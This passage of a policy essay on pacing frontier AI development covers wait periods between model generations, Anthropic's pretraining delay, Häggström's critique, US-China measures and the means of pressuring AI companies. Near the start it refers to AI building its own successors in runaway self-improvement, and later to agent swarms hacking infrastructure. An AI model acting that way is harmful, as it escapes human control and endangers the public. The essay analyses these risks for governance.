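The wait is more useful as a limit on how fast the feedback can run. If every model has to wait 14 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, and with a 90-day wait there can be at most four. Companies still need weeks or months to train a model, so Anthropic's 14 days would matter only if AI could build its own successors within days. Even then, a company could introduce many small improvements and argue that none was significant enough to require a wait.

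Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. If the delay is real, it is the best example so far of an AI company restraining itself without the threat of a penalty. It also fits the Seoul promise, since Anthropic waited because it decided that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model.

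In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter questioned whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans, since the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to move on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Published records of Anthropic's compute use could settle the question, but so far the company has chosen the standard, set the length of the pause and reported on its own compliance.

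### Too little, or too much?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers all this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days give humanity

6 × 14 = 84 days.

He calls this optimistic, because it assumes research stops completely during each wait. If each new model makes research 20% faster and Anthropic's researchers keep working with the old one, the six waits add up to only two weeks.

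Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer waits unless competitors do the same, and argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever anyone else does. He wants Anthropic and OpenAI to stop unilaterally and raise the alarm.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He also believes careful developers can make the risk very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

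A commenter under StanislavKrym's post put numbers on this position. Suppose things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic leads and 60% if a less careful company does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet, as long as it changes nobody else's behaviour. But Häggström's side hopes that a dramatic halt would persuade others to stop too. If a general halt raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%, stopping alone would be the better choice when its probability *q* of causing one satisfies

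0.95 × *q* + 0.60 × (1 − *q*) > 0.80, which means *q* > 57%.

Someone who thinks the race will probably end badly whoever leads it needs a much smaller *q*. If we replace 80% with 30% and 60% with 20%, a 13% chance of a general halt is enough. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Häggström therefore depends on how dangerous they think a well-run AI company is.

Others object that any restraint helps China catch up. Amodei shares the worry but thinks the United States has time for some caution. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not slow down as well, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and four to eight such delays would use up all of it.

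His other reply is that the United States can hold China back in other ways, chiefly by restricting exports of AI chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this and lists three bills he supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Lifland and colleagues argued that slowing AI development in America would also slow it in China, because Chinese companies learn from American models. That argument is weaker if OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy, as the same commenter believes. A company that protects its lead this way can pause for longer without losing it, but its pause does less to slow its rivals.

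### What the UN and a hotline can do

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and write a yearly report on the evidence. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together once a year. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI, and neither can inspect a company, demand its data or punish anyone.

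The Assembly approved the panel's membership in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, voted against it and so is on record as opposing the body that would be the natural place to work out an AI boundary.

A scientific panel with members from many countries could still help if it credibly narrowed the range in which the danger from AI might begin. In the laboratory games, groups cooperated far better when they knew roughly where the danger began. But the panel would need companies' unpublished results, and the companies decide whether to share them. The Dialogue could show which governments would support a limit, though any agreement would have to be negotiated elsewhere.

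The United States and China have a more practical project, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up in September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, and Amodei welcomed this. The American and Soviet governments set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It gave them a quick way to clear up misunderstandings, though it didn't limit any weapons.

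The attack on Hugging Face shows why a hotline for AI could matter. If a swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the United States. A phone call could keep that mistake from turning into a conflict. Reports of serious incidents might also bring the two governments' views of the danger closer together. That would matter because, in the two-developer game, a limit could be self-enforcing only if both sides thought the risk was high. But each government decides what to report, so a hotline cannot show that the other side is keeping to a limit.

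### Fines, lawsuits and government requests

National governments, companies and the public have other ways to put pressure on AI developers. Most of these are sanctions too, since someone penalizes a breach. They differ from UN sanctions mainly in who imposes the penalty.

| Means | Who could use it | Against whom | Is it a sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | National and state governments | Companies within their reach | Yes |
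| Liability | Courts, when victims sue | Companies within their reach | Yes, but only after the harm |
| Chip supply | The United States and a few allies | Countries that cannot make enough advanced chips | Only if supply depends on compliance |
| Market access | Large markets such as the EU | Companies that want to sell there | Yes, if a breach closes the market |
| Club of states | The members together | Outsiders and expelled members | Yes |
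| Payments | Governments or a common fund | Anyone who wants the money | Losing the payment works like a fine |
| Publicity | Researchers, journalists, employees | Companies that depend on their reputation | Not formally, but customers and staff can leave |

California's SB 53 makes voluntary frameworks enforceable by letting the state fine companies that break their own, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would stop them from promising too little, and the EU's code of practice for AI companies takes this approach.

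More American laws of this kind may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published frameworks. Members of Congress have taken ideas from the states. A LawAI commentary describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a safety bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte had long sought a partner for a bill that would override state AI laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further.

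The US government has also restricted new models without any such law. It asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking ability, and later, in 2026, it asked OpenAI to show GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at first, so that officials could assess the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the limited preview (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

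These requests worked quickly, and they show that a government can restrain a leading company without first fining it. But they are weak evidence that limits hold without sanctions, because a company knows the government can harm its business in many ways. LawAI questions the legal basis for the government's interventions and objects that companies have no fair procedure for contesting them.

Courts provide another kind of pressure. Amodei thinks AI companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every regulation. But he thinks liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees.

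A lawsuit can take no more from a company than the company owns. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If it caused $10 trillion of damage, a court could take the whole company and still recover only about 14% of that. Other people would bear the rest, so lawsuits deter ordinary accidents better than catastrophes, and nobody can sue after the very worst ones.

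### Chips, markets and clubs

A few countries control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so they could cut off a country that exceeded an AI limit. The drafts by Aguirre and MIRI both rely on this. American export controls already restrict China's supply. A sanction gives a country a reason to comply because it ends when the breach ends, but if the export controls stay in place whatever China does, they slow its AI development without giving it a reason to accept a limit.

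Amodei wants the United States to pursue cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls". These aims partly conflict. Offering China chips in return for inspections would turn the controls into an incentive, but would also give China more computing power, which the controls are meant to prevent. A compromise might be a small, monitored supply that stops if inspectors find a breach.

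The United States faces no equivalent threat over chips, because its companies design most of them and its allies make them. China could retaliate in other ways, for example by restricting exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. It refines most of the world's supply, and it threatened such restrictions during a trade dispute in 2025. Each country can therefore hurt the other without a UN resolution, but so far they have used this power in disputes over trade and technology, not to enforce an AI limit.

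Making market access depend on compliance is a milder tool. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, and a US government guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, advises American companies to check their compliance before launching a product there. A country can set such a condition on its own and apply it to foreign companies, so more countries can use this tool than can control chips.

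But a company can leave a small market if it earns more by ignoring the rules than by selling there. Market rules also have little effect on models that companies don't release. A developer that uses an AI for its own research doesn't need foreign customers for it, and automated research is the use that worries Amodei most.

Several countries could form a club that combines their markets and chips. Members would accept a limit and trade freely in AI with one another. They would penalize outsiders, as the ozone treaty did and Nordhaus's climate club would. Amodei's second step, coordination among democracies, could grow into a similar club, although he proposes no penalty for outsiders. He warns that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems and need government support. Competitors who agree to slow down their products can easily violate antitrust law, which exists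 to stop companies from restricting supply together.

A club led by the United States could put heavy pressure on a country such as Canada or the United Arab Emirates. It would add little to the existing controls on China, and its other members could not easily expel the United States. A club that included both the United States and China could put very strong pressure on all other countries, but the two would still have to trust each other.

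### Paying companies, and shaming them

Poorer countries joined the ozone treaty partly because richer ones paid for the switch to new chemicals. A similar fund for AI could, for example, give countries with few chips of their own cheap access to approved models if they agreed not to build larger ones. Most of these countries have no prospect of building a frontier model anyway, so the fund would be fairly affordable but would add little restraint.

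Paying the leaders would cost far more. In the two-developer game with a 10% chance of disaster, each developer gained 17 or 18 by crossing the limit, depending on what its rival did. Paying each slightly more than 18 on condition that it held back would make restraint the better choice whatever its rival did, at a total cost of about 36. Each developer would also avoid an average loss of 10 from the race, but their combined gain of 20 would not cover the payments. The rest of the world would have to pay, which could still be worth it if a disaster would harm everyone.

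Voters might not like paying AI companies not to do something dangerous. The payments would look a lot like a ransom, and they could go to companies such as Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Governments could make the reward less conspicuous by giving contracts only to companies that accept audits. Losing a large contract would then hurt a company as much as a fine.

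Publicity takes fewer resources than any other form of pressure, and it is the only one in the table that needs no government. It helped end the illegal production of CFC-11 in China. Amodei relies on it for what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Amodei writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

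This mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but the main evidence for it comes from the head of the company that benefits. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same, and that its safety practices are still too weak to justify this. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says the approach still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully, which Mowshowitz sees as another reason not to run both races.

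The public scores have had a mixed effect. Companies kept weakening some commitments while several organisations were grading them. The Chinese signatories of the Seoul promises published no frameworks, even after critics pointed out that these were missing. A ranking also puts the least pressure on the top company, and Anthropic could lead with a score of 34%.

Companies may find employees harder to ignore than a bad grade. Employees often know about a breach before any auditor does, and a company cannot easily replace its best researchers. The 1,100 who signed the pacing letter asked their government for help, but they could also refuse to work on a model that broke a limit. Such a refusal would in effect be a sanction, and it would work best where people can speak out and change jobs without fear of the state.
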